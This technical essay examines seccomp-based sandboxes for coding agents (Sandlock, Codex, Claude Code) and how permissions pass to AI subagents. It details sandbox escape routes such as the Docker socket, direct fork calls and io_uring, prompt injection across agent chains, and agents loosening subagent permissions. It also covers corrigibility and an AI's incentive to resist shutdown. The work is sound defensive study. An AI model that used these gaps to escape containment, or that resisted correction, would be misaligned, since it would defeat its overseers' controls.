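Only a command's descendants inherit its filter, so the command may be able to get around it by using a process outside the sandbox. Docker's background service, for example, accepts requests over a Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. If a sandboxed command requests a container, the service starts it using the service's own rights, and the container does not inherit the command's filter. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine. Agent sandboxes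 therefore have to control access to sockets as well as files.

### Sandlock's steps between fork and exec

Cong Wang proposed the redirect patches for use by the Sandlock sandbox. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe it as a program of about 7,000 lines that runs on a developer's own machine without root rights or containers. They assume that a command may be hostile, but they trust the kernel, the agent and Sandlock's supervisor.

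The source code of the June 2026 version, in Sandlock's *context.rs*, gives the order in which the child restricts itself:

1. It moves to a new process group, which lets the parent pause or kill the group with one signal.
2. It asks the kernel to kill it if the parent exits, and checks that the parent is still alive.
3. It applies optional settings, such as which processor cores to use, and changes to its working directory.
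4. It sets no_new_privs, which an ordinary user needs for both Landlock and seccomp.
5. It applies the Landlock rules.
6. It installs the seccomp filter and sends the parent the number of the listener's descriptor through a pipe.
7. It waits for the parent to report that the supervisor is ready.
8. It closes the file descriptors that the command should not receive, sets the environment variables and calls exec.

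The wait in step 7 must come before step 8 because the child uses `openat` and `close` to find and close its descriptors, and the filter holds both calls for the supervisor. Closing the descriptors keeps the command from using any connection the agent had open.

### Kernel rules and supervisor decisions

Wang and Zheng's rule is to make each decision at the earliest point where Sandlock can make it safely. If the answer is known before exec, it becomes a fixed rule in the kernel. If it depends on what the command does later, the filter returns notify:

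| Decision | Where Sandlock makes it |
|---|---|
| Which directories the command can read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it can connect to, if any host is acceptable | Landlock |
| Whether it can mount disks, trace processes or load kernel modules | Seccomp filter, which refuses |
| Which hosts it can connect to | Supervisor |
| Which web addresses it can request, and whether it can send data to them | Supervisor, with a local proxy |
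| How many processes it can start and how much memory it can request | Supervisor |
| Whether to keep its changes to files | Supervisor, which stores them separately until the command ends |

The filter blocks a list of system calls and allows the rest. This is less safe than allowing only listed calls, but such a list would have to include every call needed by any program a model might run.

A single filter returns the first verdict it reaches, even if a later instruction would return a more restrictive one. Sandlock's filter checks most of the calls it holds before those it refuses. According to a comment in the source, the filter would return notify for a call on both lists, and the refusal would never take effect. The developers therefore put `shmget`, which creates memory that processes can share, on only one list at a time.

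The supervisor makes connections on the command's behalf, using its own copy of the address. Sandlock looks up the permitted host names once, at the start, so an attacker who controls a domain cannot later point it at a different machine.

Exec is harder because a supervisor cannot perform it for another process, so Sandlock has to let the kernel continue the call. This creates the check-then-use race. If the agent's developer wants to inspect the arguments of new programs, Sandlock first uses `ptrace` to stop every thread and process that could change those arguments in memory. If it can't stop them all, it refuses the exec.

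The limits on processes and memory are weaker. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests, not what it uses, and Wang and Zheng recommend using the kernel's own resource controls against programs that try to exhaust memory. They also write that a counter limits all fork-like calls. In the June source, however, the filter normally holds `clone` and `clone3`, but it holds the older `fork` call only when Sandlock has to inspect new programs. A hostile program that calls `fork` directly may therefore be able to avoid the counter.

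### Tightening the rules while a command runs

An agent often needs the network to install packages but not to run the tests that follow. If both steps are part of one command, a fixed filter has to allow the network throughout. Sandlock lets the agent's developer supply a function, called `policy_fn`, that can change the rules at the point between them:

1. The command installs its packages, and the supervisor makes the permitted network connections.
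2. The command calls exec to start the test program. The filter returns notify, and the supervisor passes the program's arguments to the function.
3. The function recognises the start of the tests and withdraws access to all network addresses.
4. The supervisor lets the exec continue. When the test program later tries to connect to a server, the supervisor refuses.

The filter never changes. It has returned notify for `connect` since the start, but the supervisor now responds differently. Sandlock can tighten decisions this way only for calls the filter already sends to the supervisor.

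The filter does not cover `write`, so a program that opened a connection during the installation and is still running can probably keep sending data over it after step 3.

Recognising a program by its name is also unreliable. Wang and Zheng point out that hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version. They recommend using the name only to decide when to tighten the rules, and relying on file and network restrictions for containment.

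In the August 2026 version of Sandlock's Go library (Sandlock, 2026), developers can block a path while the sandbox is running and later unblock it. Some functions permanently restrict the network, memory and number of processes. Another function can grant network addresses, but only up to a limit fixed at the start. These guarantees depend on the supervisor's code, so an attacker who took over the supervisor could ignore them. The Landlock rules would still apply, and the filter would still refuse the same calls.

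### Pipelines with different restrictions

Some tasks need a combination of abilities that no single program should have. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent's model reads, and the model may follow them. This is most dangerous when the same process can read private data and send messages to the outside world.

Sandlock can split such a task into stages connected by pipes, each with its own restrictions. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and the second converts the text to capital letters. The second stage cannot access the file's directory, so an attacker who takes over that stage can read only what arrives through the pipe.

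Sandlock starts every stage from the same parent, which is less restricted than the stages, so no stage inherits another's restrictions. The build tool did the same with the compiler and the linker. An agent can use this arrangement to give one stage access to the private data and another access to the network.

Sandlock does not check what passes through the pipe. An attacker who controls one stage can put hostile instructions in its output, or send private data to a later stage that has network access. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the developer has to divide the task sensibly.

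### Sandlock's measurements

Wang and Zheng ran all their tests on one workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They measured start-up with `/bin/echo`, which prints its arguments and exits, and took the median of 20 runs. For Redis, an in-memory database, they took the median of five runs, each with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
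|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and finishing `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis response time, 99th percentile | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long as without a sandbox |
| Sending a 256-byte message and receiving a reply | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Sandlock added about 5 ms to start-up and was 44 times faster than Docker from start to finish. But in the listing for an October 2026 conference talk, Wang (2026) wrote that a container or small virtual machine takes about 100 ms to start, and by that figure Sandlock would be about 17 times faster.

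The Redis result shows that Sandlock adds almost no overhead when few calls reach the supervisor. The message test shows the overhead when many do. Both programs in that test ran under Sandlock, so each exchange involved two supervised messages, at roughly 17 microseconds (µs) each. This delay would hardly affect an agent's speed, because a request to an AI model takes at least a tenth of a second.

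Sandlock can also load a program's data once and fork many confined workers that share it. Wang and Zheng created 1,000 workers in about 530 ms, or about 1,900 a second. Registering each worker with the supervisor before it could run took most of that time. Without support for `policy_fn`, the rate was about 30% higher.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the restrictions, such as reading a forbidden file and exceeding the process limit, and all ten gave the expected result. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary, and they tested only a handful of common developer tools.

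### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses seccomp more narrowly. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), it restricts file access with bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in new namespaces with its own view of the file system, and then uses a seccomp filter mainly to control network access.

Zerobox, a separate project whose code closely matches Codex's, uses such a filter. With the network off, the filter blocks `connect`, `bind` and most other network calls. It allows `recvfrom` because some development tools use it to communicate with their own child processes. The filter also blocks `ptrace` and the calls that read or write another process's memory.

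The filter blocks io_uring too, as Sandlock's does. io_uring lets a program place file and network operations in a queue it shares with the kernel. The kernel does not run seccomp filters on these operations, so a program could use io_uring to open a connection even if a filter refused `connect`.

Codex can also give a command limited network access through a proxy. It places the command in a network namespace with no outside connection, sets up a bridge from there to the proxy, and then installs a filter that blocks new Unix sockets. The command can reach the proxy with ordinary internet sockets but can't use a Unix socket to bypass it. Codex has to set up the bridge before the filter because the bridge uses a Unix socket.

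If a user allows full network access without a proxy, Zerobox installs no seccomp filter. The command can then also use `ptrace` and io_uring, which the filter would otherwise block and which have uses beyond networking.

Codex's restrictions cover the commands it runs and their descendants. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives `git`, package managers and test programs as examples. Because filters belong to threads, an earlier version of Codex could create a new thread, restrict only that thread and start the command from it. The command then inherited restrictions that the rest of Codex did not have. OpenAI replaced this with a separate helper program, partly because the thread method was harder to reason about.

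### Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, also uses bubblewrap on Linux. Its seccomp filter has an even narrower purpose, to stop commands from creating Unix sockets. Bubblewrap removes direct network access, and a proxy handles permitted connections. As of October 2026, installing the filter was optional, and the sandbox was off by default.

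The filter cannot refuse only Docker's Unix socket, because it can't read the path that tells one Unix socket from another, so it refuses them all. The table compares the filters' treatment of new sockets:

| Sandbox | Internet sockets | Unix sockets |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, network off | Refused | Allowed, but `connect` fails |
| Codex, network through a proxy | Allowed | Refused |
| sandbox-runtime, with the optional filter | Allowed | Refused |

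In the last two rows, the network namespace keeps the internet sockets from reaching anything except the proxy.

A filter's coverage depends on where in the process tree it starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts each shell command and its children. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, it does not cover the built-in file tools, which run inside Claude Code. It also does not cover hooks (commands Claude Code runs automatically at certain points) or MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). Claude Code starts these as separate children, so they do not inherit a shell command's restrictions.

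A user can instead start Claude Code with sandbox-runtime by typing `srt claude`, which also puts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the sandbox. But the rules must then allow everything Claude Code needs, including access to the model and to its own settings. Anthropic recommends denying writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration. Otherwise a sandboxed session could change them so that new code runs outside the sandbox the next time.

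### When a container blocks the inner sandbox

Developers often run coding agents in containers, and a container's restrictions can prevent the agent from adding stricter ones. With Docker's default filter, this happens as follows:

1. Docker starts the container under a filter that refuses `unshare` and the flags of `clone` that create new namespaces.
2. The agent starts bubblewrap to confine a command.
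3. Bubblewrap tries to create a user namespace, which would give it the rights it needs to rearrange the command's view of the file system.
4. The outer filter refuses, and bubblewrap cannot set up the inner sandbox.

Bubblewrap needs the new namespace only to restrict the command's access, but the kernel cannot determine why a program makes the system call that creates one. A hostile program could make the same call to reach kernel code that Docker's filter is meant to protect. An ordinary seccomp filter is easier to add inside the container because it does not need a namespace.

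Ubuntu 24.04 causes a similar problem without a container. Its default settings for AppArmor, a Linux Security Module, stop ordinary programs from gaining rights through new user namespaces. An administrator can make an exception for bubblewrap that does not extend to the commands it runs. A seccomp filter cannot make an exception for a named program, because the data it checks does not include the calling program's name.

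OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's sandbox may not work in a container that blocks the operations it needs. Developers can grant the container more capabilities, or turn off the inner sandbox with Codex's `danger-full-access` mode and rely on the container alone. OpenAI warns that in this mode a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex credentials, and recommends it only for trusted projects. In restrictive containers, developers can instead keep bubblewrap but skip mounting a new `/proc`, the directory through which Linux provides information about processes.

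Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets its sandbox work in Docker without privileged namespaces, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the protection. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed the setting as necessary for the inner sandbox in unprivileged containers.

Users may also not notice that the sandbox failed to start. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead.

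Sandlock does not need namespaces for its basic restrictions, but it is limited to one listener per filter chain. So when one Sandlock runs inside another, the inner one installs a filter that only refuses calls and has no supervisor of its own. The outer supervisor still handles calls from the inner programs. The inner sandbox can add Landlock rules and refuse more calls, but it cannot make separate decisions about hosts or arguments.

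Sandlock may wrongly detect nesting inside Docker. The June version checks whether the current process already has any seccomp filter, and Docker's default filter meets this test even though it has no Sandlock supervisor. Sandlock would then start without a supervisor and could not enforce rules that depend on one, even if the container's filter chain could accept a listener.

The bubblewrap sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code are unlikely to start inside Sandlock, because Sandlock's filter blocks `unshare` and `mount`, both of which bubblewrap needs.

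## Which lessons hold for constraints on AI subagents

A coding agent can start other agents as well as commands. Suppose a developer configures an agent's software to block its access to certain files and most of the network, then asks the agent to update the libraries a project uses. The agent has one subagent read the release notes and another run the tests. Whether the limits also apply to the subagents depends on how the subagents run.

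### Where a subagent runs

A subagent is often not a process at all. In Claude Code, it is a second conversation with the model inside the same session. The model, which runs on a remote server, can only request tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command. The agent framework, an ordinary program on the developer's machine, carries them out. Which seccomp filters apply depends on which process makes the system calls:

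| The subagent's action | Process that makes the system calls | Filters that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a shell command | A child of the framework | The framework's, plus any the child installs before exec |
| Edits a file with a built-in tool | The framework | The framework's |
| Gets Docker to start a container | Docker's service, then the container | Docker's own |
| Works in a session on another machine | A process on that machine | That machine's |

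If the developer starts the whole framework under a filter, the filter covers the commands and file edits of every local subagent, but nothing outside the framework's own process tree. The kernel also can't distinguish between two subagents if the same thread edits files for both. The framework itself has to pass on the limits in cases that process ancestry doesn't cover.

### How frameworks pass permissions to subagents

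According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code subagent gets the main conversation's tools by default, apart from a few such as the one for asking the user a question. A definition file can restrict the subagent to fewer tools, but can also give it access that the main conversation lacks, such as a connection to an MCP server.

The file can also set a permission mode, which determines when Claude Code has to ask the user. Manual mode asks before edits and most commands, and "accept edits" approves file edits in the project without asking. Plan mode is for exploring and proposing changes. "Don't ask" refuses whatever would otherwise need a question, and bypass mode skips nearly all questions. The subagent's actual mode depends on both settings:

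| Main conversation | Subagent's definition | Subagent runs in |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Accept edits | Accept edits |
| Manual | Bypass | Manual |
| Accept edits | Plan | Accept edits |
| Plan | Accept edits | Plan |
| Plan | Don't ask | Plan, with refusals in place of questions |

So a subagent can edit files without asking even when its parent would have to ask, but it can't enter bypass mode unless its parent is already in it.

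Codex passes the current sandbox policy on to subagents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* as it stood in June 2026. A custom agent's file can override the sandbox settings. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only agent but states no rule that the override must be stricter than the parent's policy. The user's choices during the session take precedence over the file. By default, a subagent can't start further subagents.

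Deep Agents, LangChain's library for building agents, also passes the parent's file rules to subagents by default. If a subagent has its own list of rules, that list replaces the parent's entirely, and an empty list gives the subagent unrestricted access through the built-in file tools.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, comes closest to seccomp. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, the tools denied to an agent are normally denied to its subagents too. The operator (the person who runs the system) can make an exception. For example, an agent that reads incoming messages may not be allowed to run commands, but the operator can let it hand work to a named coding agent that is. The exception lifts only the first agent's own denials, not restrictions from other sources, and the coding agent can't pass it to a third agent.

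In all four systems, extra permissions come from configuration and not from the parent's request alone. Like the build tool that started the compiler and the linker under different filters, the framework is less restricted than the agents it runs. It can also become a target, as a broker can. If an attacker uses a malicious message to take over OpenClaw's message-reading agent, they can try to get the coding agent to run commands.

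### Enforcement below the agent

Seccomp is effective because the kernel runs the filter and the program can't interfere. An instruction in a subagent's prompt not to open a certain folder isn't enforced in this way, because it depends on the model following it. A framework's permission rules are enforced, because the framework controls whether each tool call runs. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool call applies even in bypass mode.

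This check covers much less once a command is running. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code applies a rule against writing to files under `/secrets` to its file tools and to shell commands such as `tee`, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. LangChain's file rules don't cover shell commands or custom tools. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, likewise separates permissions, which act on tool calls, from the sandbox, which limits the processes that a command starts.

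An agent system needs the framework to check tool calls and the operating system to restrict commands, and it has to keep agents from changing either set of rules. Claude can write subagent definition files, and Claude Code normally picks up changes to them within seconds. An agent with permission to write these files could define a subagent with a looser permission mode than its own and then start it. Claude Code guards against one version of this by ignoring the permission modes, hooks and MCP servers in subagent definitions that come with plugins.

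### Inheritance by default

A forked process always inherits its parent's filter chain, but an agent framework needs code to pass on limits every time it starts a subagent. A small difference in configuration can determine whether the subagent inherits them. In Deep Agents, a subagent keeps its parent's restrictions if the list of rules is left out, but loses them if the list is empty.

Some limits in Claude Code do not carry over to subagents. A user can list the types of subagent that the main agent may start. But if a subagent's own definition contains such a list, Claude Code ignores the list and lets the subagent start other types, up to the limit on nesting. A general rule against a particular type is safer.

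Written instructions are even less reliable. Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and planning start without the project's instruction file. Anthropic advises users to repeat any rule these subagents need, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory", when asking Claude to delegate the work.

For subagents to inherit their parent's limits, every way of starting, resuming or handing over a subagent has to go through the same code, which attaches those limits. OpenClaw does something similar for a group of tools that subagents are never allowed to use. It recomputes this restriction on every turn, including in resumed sessions, and ordinary settings can't override it.

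### Intersection of permissions

Let *P* be the set of actions that the parent may take and *Q* the set that the subagent's own definition allows. Seccomp's rule would give the subagent the intersection of *P* and *Q*, so delegation could never add permissions. The earlier proof works for any actions, not just system calls, provided that the system can determine whether each action is in *P* and whether it is in *Q*.

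Claude Code follows this rule for denials but not for permission modes. A denied call stays denied for the main conversation and every subagent. However, the looser mode applies both when a subagent defined with "accept edits" runs under a parent in manual mode and when a subagent defined for planning runs under a parent that accepts edits. In the second case, the subagent has no more rights than its parent, but the user who marked it as a planner may expect it not to edit anything.

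Codex has a similar problem. If the user has turned off the sandbox for the session, it stays off even for a custom agent whose file says "read-only". Codex also has two systems for setting permissions, and OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that they do not compose. If a user configures both, Codex normally applies the older settings and ignores the newer ones.

Permission modes are hard to combine because they don't form a single scale from strict to loose. Plan mode can prompt the user to approve an edit that "don't ask" would refuse, but "don't ask" allows an edit the user approved in advance, which plan mode would still prompt for. Claude Code handles this pair well by keeping the subagent in plan mode and refusing anything that would prompt the user, so the restrictions of both modes apply.

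An agent system therefore needs either sets of permitted actions that it can compare or a rule for each pair of modes. It also must recheck a tool call if a person or program edits it after the first check, for the same reason that the kernel reruns its filters when a tracer changes a system call.

### Permissions that can grow

No agent framework described here follows seccomp's rule that restrictions can be added but never removed. Users grant permissions as they work, and an agent that could never receive a new one would often have to start again. The useful question is who can widen the limits. The user can approve a waiting request or change a subagent's permission settings, but Anthropic states that no message from one agent to another can do either.

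The user's approval can apply beyond the subagent that asked for it. Suppose the test-running subagent is running in the background and asks to use a command, and the user allows it for the rest of the session. Claude Code then applies that approval to the whole session, including the main conversation. The child's request has removed a restriction from its parent, which can't happen in a filter tree.

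To come close to seccomp's guarantee, a system would have to set some limits that nobody can lift while the agent runs, and let users grant permissions only within them. Starting the framework under a seccomp filter or in a container does this for local actions. For other actions, an approval should cover one subagent and end with its task. A person can still make a bad decision, especially if a hijacked subagent explains its own request.

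### Snapshots and revocation

Filters that a parent process adds later don't apply to its existing children. The same rule can be a serious drawback for AI agents, because subagents may still be working when the user discovers that a website or tool is unsafe.

In OpenClaw, existing subagents can lose permissions but not gain them. OpenClaw records a subagent's policy at creation, and permissions that the operator adds later do not apply to it. Before a subagent acts, OpenClaw checks whether the operator has withdrawn any exceptions and refuses actions that depended on them. It does not undo actions already under way. Checking for withdrawals is safer than relying only on the policy recorded at creation. To do the same, another framework would need to store each subagent's original policy and consult a current list of withdrawals before each action.

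A withdrawal also has to apply to finished subagents, because some frameworks can restart them. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent keeps its conversation history and the tools from its first run.

### When the supervisor is gone

If a seccomp supervisor exits and no other process holds its listener, any system call that needs its decision fails. Agent frameworks follow the same rule in some cases. When Codex runs without a user present, an action that needs a new approval fails and the parent receives the error. After a restart, OpenClaw resumes an interrupted subagent only if it can confirm that the person who authorised the work still has that authority. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, OpenClaw never substitutes the system's own authority for that person's.

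Other checks can fail or be skipped without stopping the agent. Anthropic describes a subagent that may only read from a database. A hook, here a small script, blocks shell commands that would change data. If the script's file isn't marked as executable, the hook fails and blocks nothing. If the subagent's definition comes from a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, Claude Code skips the hook and still runs the subagent.

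A spelling mistake can have the same effect. Claude Code ignores unrecognised fields in a definition file, so if the user misspells `disallowedTools`, the subagent keeps the tools the user meant to take away. Seccomp is stricter, since the kernel can kill a process if its filter returns an unrecognised verdict.

An agent system would have to refuse to start a subagent if it can't read or apply every restriction, and treat a failed check as a refusal. OpenClaw does this for its exceptions, refusing to run the subagent if part of the system can't enforce the limits on an exception.

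### Macaroons

A subagent on another machine doesn't inherit its parent's process restrictions, but the credentials it needs can carry restrictions. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed for this purpose. A macaroon gives its holder access to a service under a list of conditions, known as caveats. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat without contacting the service, but can't remove one.

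The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The service has a secret key *k*. For a token with identifier *id* and caveats *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, the signatures are

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*) and *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

Each signature serves as the key for the next one. The token contains the identifier, the caveats and the last signature, *s*ₙ. In the example with the project's libraries, it could work like this:

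1. The service that hosts the code gives the parent agent a macaroon with the caveat "this project only". Its signature is *s*₁.
2. The parent adds the caveats "read only" and "until 15:00", and computes *s*₂ and *s*₃. It sends the subagent the identifier, the three caveats and *s*₃.
3. The subagent tries to change a file in the project. The service uses *k* to recompute the signatures and confirms that the last one is *s*₃. It then checks every caveat and refuses the change because of "read only".
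4. Suppose the subagent deletes the last two caveats and tries again. The service now expects *s*₁, which the subagent never received and can't compute from *s*₃.

A request succeeds only if every caveat holds, so a macaroon permits the intersection of what its caveats permit. The order of the caveats matters for the signature but not for the set of permitted requests. A filter chain has the same property, but the two designs differ in other ways:

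| | Filter chain | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The kernel, at each system call | The service, at each request |
| What it restricts | One process and its later descendants | Anyone who uses that copy of the token |
| How a child gets it | Automatically, at fork | The parent has to send it |
| How to avoid a restriction | Get an unfiltered process to act | Use an earlier copy without the caveat |

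The last row matters most when agents delegate. A process that installs a filter gives up its old permissions, but an agent that adds a caveat to a macaroon still has the original, so the caveat restricts only the recipient of the new one. If the parent agent stores the original in a file the subagent can read, the subagent can use it. A careless parent can also send the subagent the original without adding a caveat. The framework should therefore add the caveats itself and keep the original out of reach.

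A macaroon can also require someone else's approval, through what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. The holder has to obtain a second macaroon, called a discharge, from a named service, which might first ask the user. If the approval service is down, the subagent's request fails. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen token, but to cancel one before it expires, the service has to keep a list of revoked tokens.

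The method works only where a service checks the tokens. A macaroon for the code host does not limit what the subagent does to files on the developer's machine.

### Delegation chains for agents

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a common layer between agents and the operating system. They argue that system call checks can't recognise a bad delegation because, at the operating system level, an agent giving a subagent too many rights looks like an ordinary exchange of data between programs.

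In the main example, an agent hands the review of a code change to one specialist agent and its release to another. An attacker hides instructions in a comment on the change. The reviewing agent reads them and writes a summary, and the release agent relies on that summary and publishes malicious code. Every operation may look normal at the kernel level, and the receiving agents have no reliable way to find out who authorised their tasks.

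In AgentKernel, a registry gives each agent a cryptographic identity, and delegation creates a chain of capabilities that others can verify. Policies combine by intersection, and the system refuses anything that no policy grants. To link an agent's permissions to what its programs do, AgentKernel monitors the process tree and uses eBPF to check system calls. This would cover a process that a tool starts, which can be missed by checking only the tool's parameters. The capability chains are more like macaroons than seccomp filters, because they have to work between agents that don't share a parent process.

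Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with existing systems. Their listed contributions include no experiment measuring how many attacks it stops or how much it slows agents down. Verified delegation would solve only part of the problem in their example, because the release agent may have a valid chain of authority and still act on a poisoned summary. AgentKernel therefore has separate parts that label untrusted text and track where an agent's memories came from.

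### Prohibitions and duties

A filter can forbid an action but can't make a program act, so a subagent that does nothing breaks no rule, even if its task was to report a security hole. A filter can even stop a subagent from carrying out a duty. If the test-running subagent has no network access, it can't send a warning to an outside service. A restriction that returns a false result is worse than one that returns an error, as in the faked `setuid()` attack. If a blocked search for known vulnerabilities returns an empty list, the subagent may report that the new libraries are safe.

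An outside program can partly compensate when a subagent fails to perform a duty. Codex can give each row of a table to a separate worker subagent, which must report its result exactly once. According to OpenAI, Codex marks the row with an error if the worker exits without reporting. Workers also have a time limit, 30 minutes by default. The parent learns that a report is missing, but Codex can't produce the missing report or verify that other workers reported honestly.

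The same reply applies to stopping a subagent. The kernel can kill a process without its cooperation, so a framework can stop a local subagent's commands even if the model tries to continue. This works only if the framework keeps track of everything the subagent started. In OpenClaw, explicitly stopping a parent also cancels its subagents and their descendants. However, commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running, and subagents continue if their parent finishes or times out.

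Stopping an agent is also less final than killing a process. Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its own servers, offers a function that stops a subagent immediately, but the subagent's stored data survives and it restarts the next time its parent calls it. Claude Code blocks Claude from resuming a subagent that the user has just stopped. If the user later restarts the subagent by typing into its transcript, Claude's messages can also restart it from then on. A reliable stop order would have to cover the agent's stored conversation and the permission to restart the agent, as well as the running program.

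Killing a process also can't make it finish safely. If a subagent is killed halfway through changing a database, the data may be left in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. To prevent this, the subagent would have to bring the work to a safe point and explain what remains, which no filter can make it do.

### A fixed vocabulary and natural language

Every system call has a number and a defined set of arguments, so a filter's author can in principle decide how to handle each one. Natural-language instructions don't map to a fixed list of actions. "Update the libraries" could include changing code that depends on them, and a user might or might not want that. File permissions can limit which files a subagent changes, but they can't block harmful changes to a file while allowing good ones.

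Delegation adds another difficulty because a subagent usually doesn't receive the user's original request. In Claude Code, most subagents start without the conversation history, and Claude writes a message describing the task. If the user said earlier not to change the program's public functions, the subagent relies on Claude to repeat that instruction. *MasDrift* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses research on how authorisation can drift as tasks pass down a chain of agents. According to Vaughan, Codex passes on a task description and a permission mode, but has no built-in way for a subagent to look up what its parent may do. One remedy is to check actions against the user's original request rather than the latest version passed down the chain.

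A child process's filters never affect its parent, but a subagent's report can contain instructions from a malicious web page, and the parent may follow them using its own, wider permissions. Claude Code labels reports as the subagent's words and scans them for some suspicious patterns, which it marks. According to Anthropic, the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious, and the parent's tool calls still have to pass the usual permission checks.

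A partial answer is to translate the user's request into rules about tool calls, which do have names and arguments. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such a policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so a malicious web page can't influence the policy. The model can still misunderstand the request, and if the request is vague, the policy will be broad and may permit harmful calls. Some conditions have no exact test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, Sapien relies on a language model's yes-or-no answer, which nobody can prove will be right.

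### Permitted acts that add up to harm

A filter keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't stop an agent from reading a private file and then sending the contents to a stranger unless it always blocks one of those two actions.

Sapien's policies cover sequences of tool calls instead. In one example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the one for sending money, and an attacker who hijacks the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, then lets it send money only to a person on that list and only in an amount that appears there.

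Sapien enforces the policy by turning it into a set of states with permitted steps between them. It tracks every state the agent's actions so far could have led to, and rejects a call if none of these states permits it. It reports the rejection to the agent, which can try something else.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the system with four models on AgentDojo and Toolathlon, two collections of tasks for agents that use tools. The agents completed a few percent fewer tasks than they did without restrictions. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would complete the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer. On Toolathlon, the policies did about twice as well as lists of permitted tools.

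These policies are not additive-only at the level of single calls, because reading the transactions allows a payment that Sapien would have refused before. The intersection argument still works for whole sequences. If a subagent's sequence of calls must satisfy both its own policy and its parent's, adding a policy can never permit a forbidden sequence. However, the two policies might require different first steps, in which case the subagent can't do anything.

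With several subagents, the history has to cover all of them. One subagent could read the private file and put its contents in a report, and another could send the report to a stranger, so neither would have done both. Sapien assumes that every tool call passes through its checks, so a subagent that runs elsewhere would escape them. Sandlock has a similar gap because it doesn't check what passes between its separate stages.

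### The corrigibility requirement

Even if all these restrictions worked, a subagent might still resist correction in every way its permissions allowed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) asks how to design an AI system that would accept correction even though its goals give it a reason not to. For example, a system whose goal is to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task afterwards. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct or stop it. It also requires a corrigible system to preserve people's ability to correct it when it creates new systems, including subagents, so it should create only systems that are corrigible too.

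This is harder than making a single agent willing to stop. Soares and colleagues examined a proposal called utility indifference, which uses two goals. *N* scores how well the system does its normal work, and *S* scores how well it shuts down. Let *N̄* be the average value of *N* that the system expects if nobody presses the stop button, and *S̄* the average value of *S* it expects if somebody does. Both depend on what the system does first. If nobody presses the button, the system's score is *N*. If somebody does, its score is *S* + *N̄* − *S̄*. With a probability *p* that somebody presses the button, the system expects

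(1 − *p*)*N̄* + *p*(*S̄* + *N̄* − *S̄*) = *N̄*.

The calculation no longer includes the probability *p*, so the system gains nothing by preventing people from pressing the button or by making them press it. But the calculation also leaves out everything that happens after a press. Suppose the system is building a subagent, and a working stop function would make the subagent slightly slower. The lost speed lowers *N̄*, while the function is useful only after a press, so its benefit isn't counted. The system would therefore leave the function out. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined was known to meet all their requirements.

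Current agents don't calculate a score like this before each action, so the result does not predict how they will behave. The requirement still shows which parts of the problem filters leave open:

| Requirement on the agent | What outside restrictions can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept correction | Keep the agent from changing its rules or killing its supervisor | Make it cooperate |
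| Not deceive or manipulate people | Limit whom it can contact | Make its permitted messages honest |
| Repair or report broken safety measures | Protect the measures from the agent | Make it report a fault |
| Create only corrigible subagents | Limit how many it starts, and give local ones the same filters | Make a subagent willing to stop |

The strictest way to meet the last requirement is to forbid subagents. Claude Code supports this with a rule that denies the tool for starting them. But an agent that can run commands may still be able to start a second AI program from the shell, or ask a remote service to run one. A seccomp filter would still apply to the program started from the shell. The remote service would receive an ordinary network request, and neither the filter nor the local stop command would apply to the agent it started.
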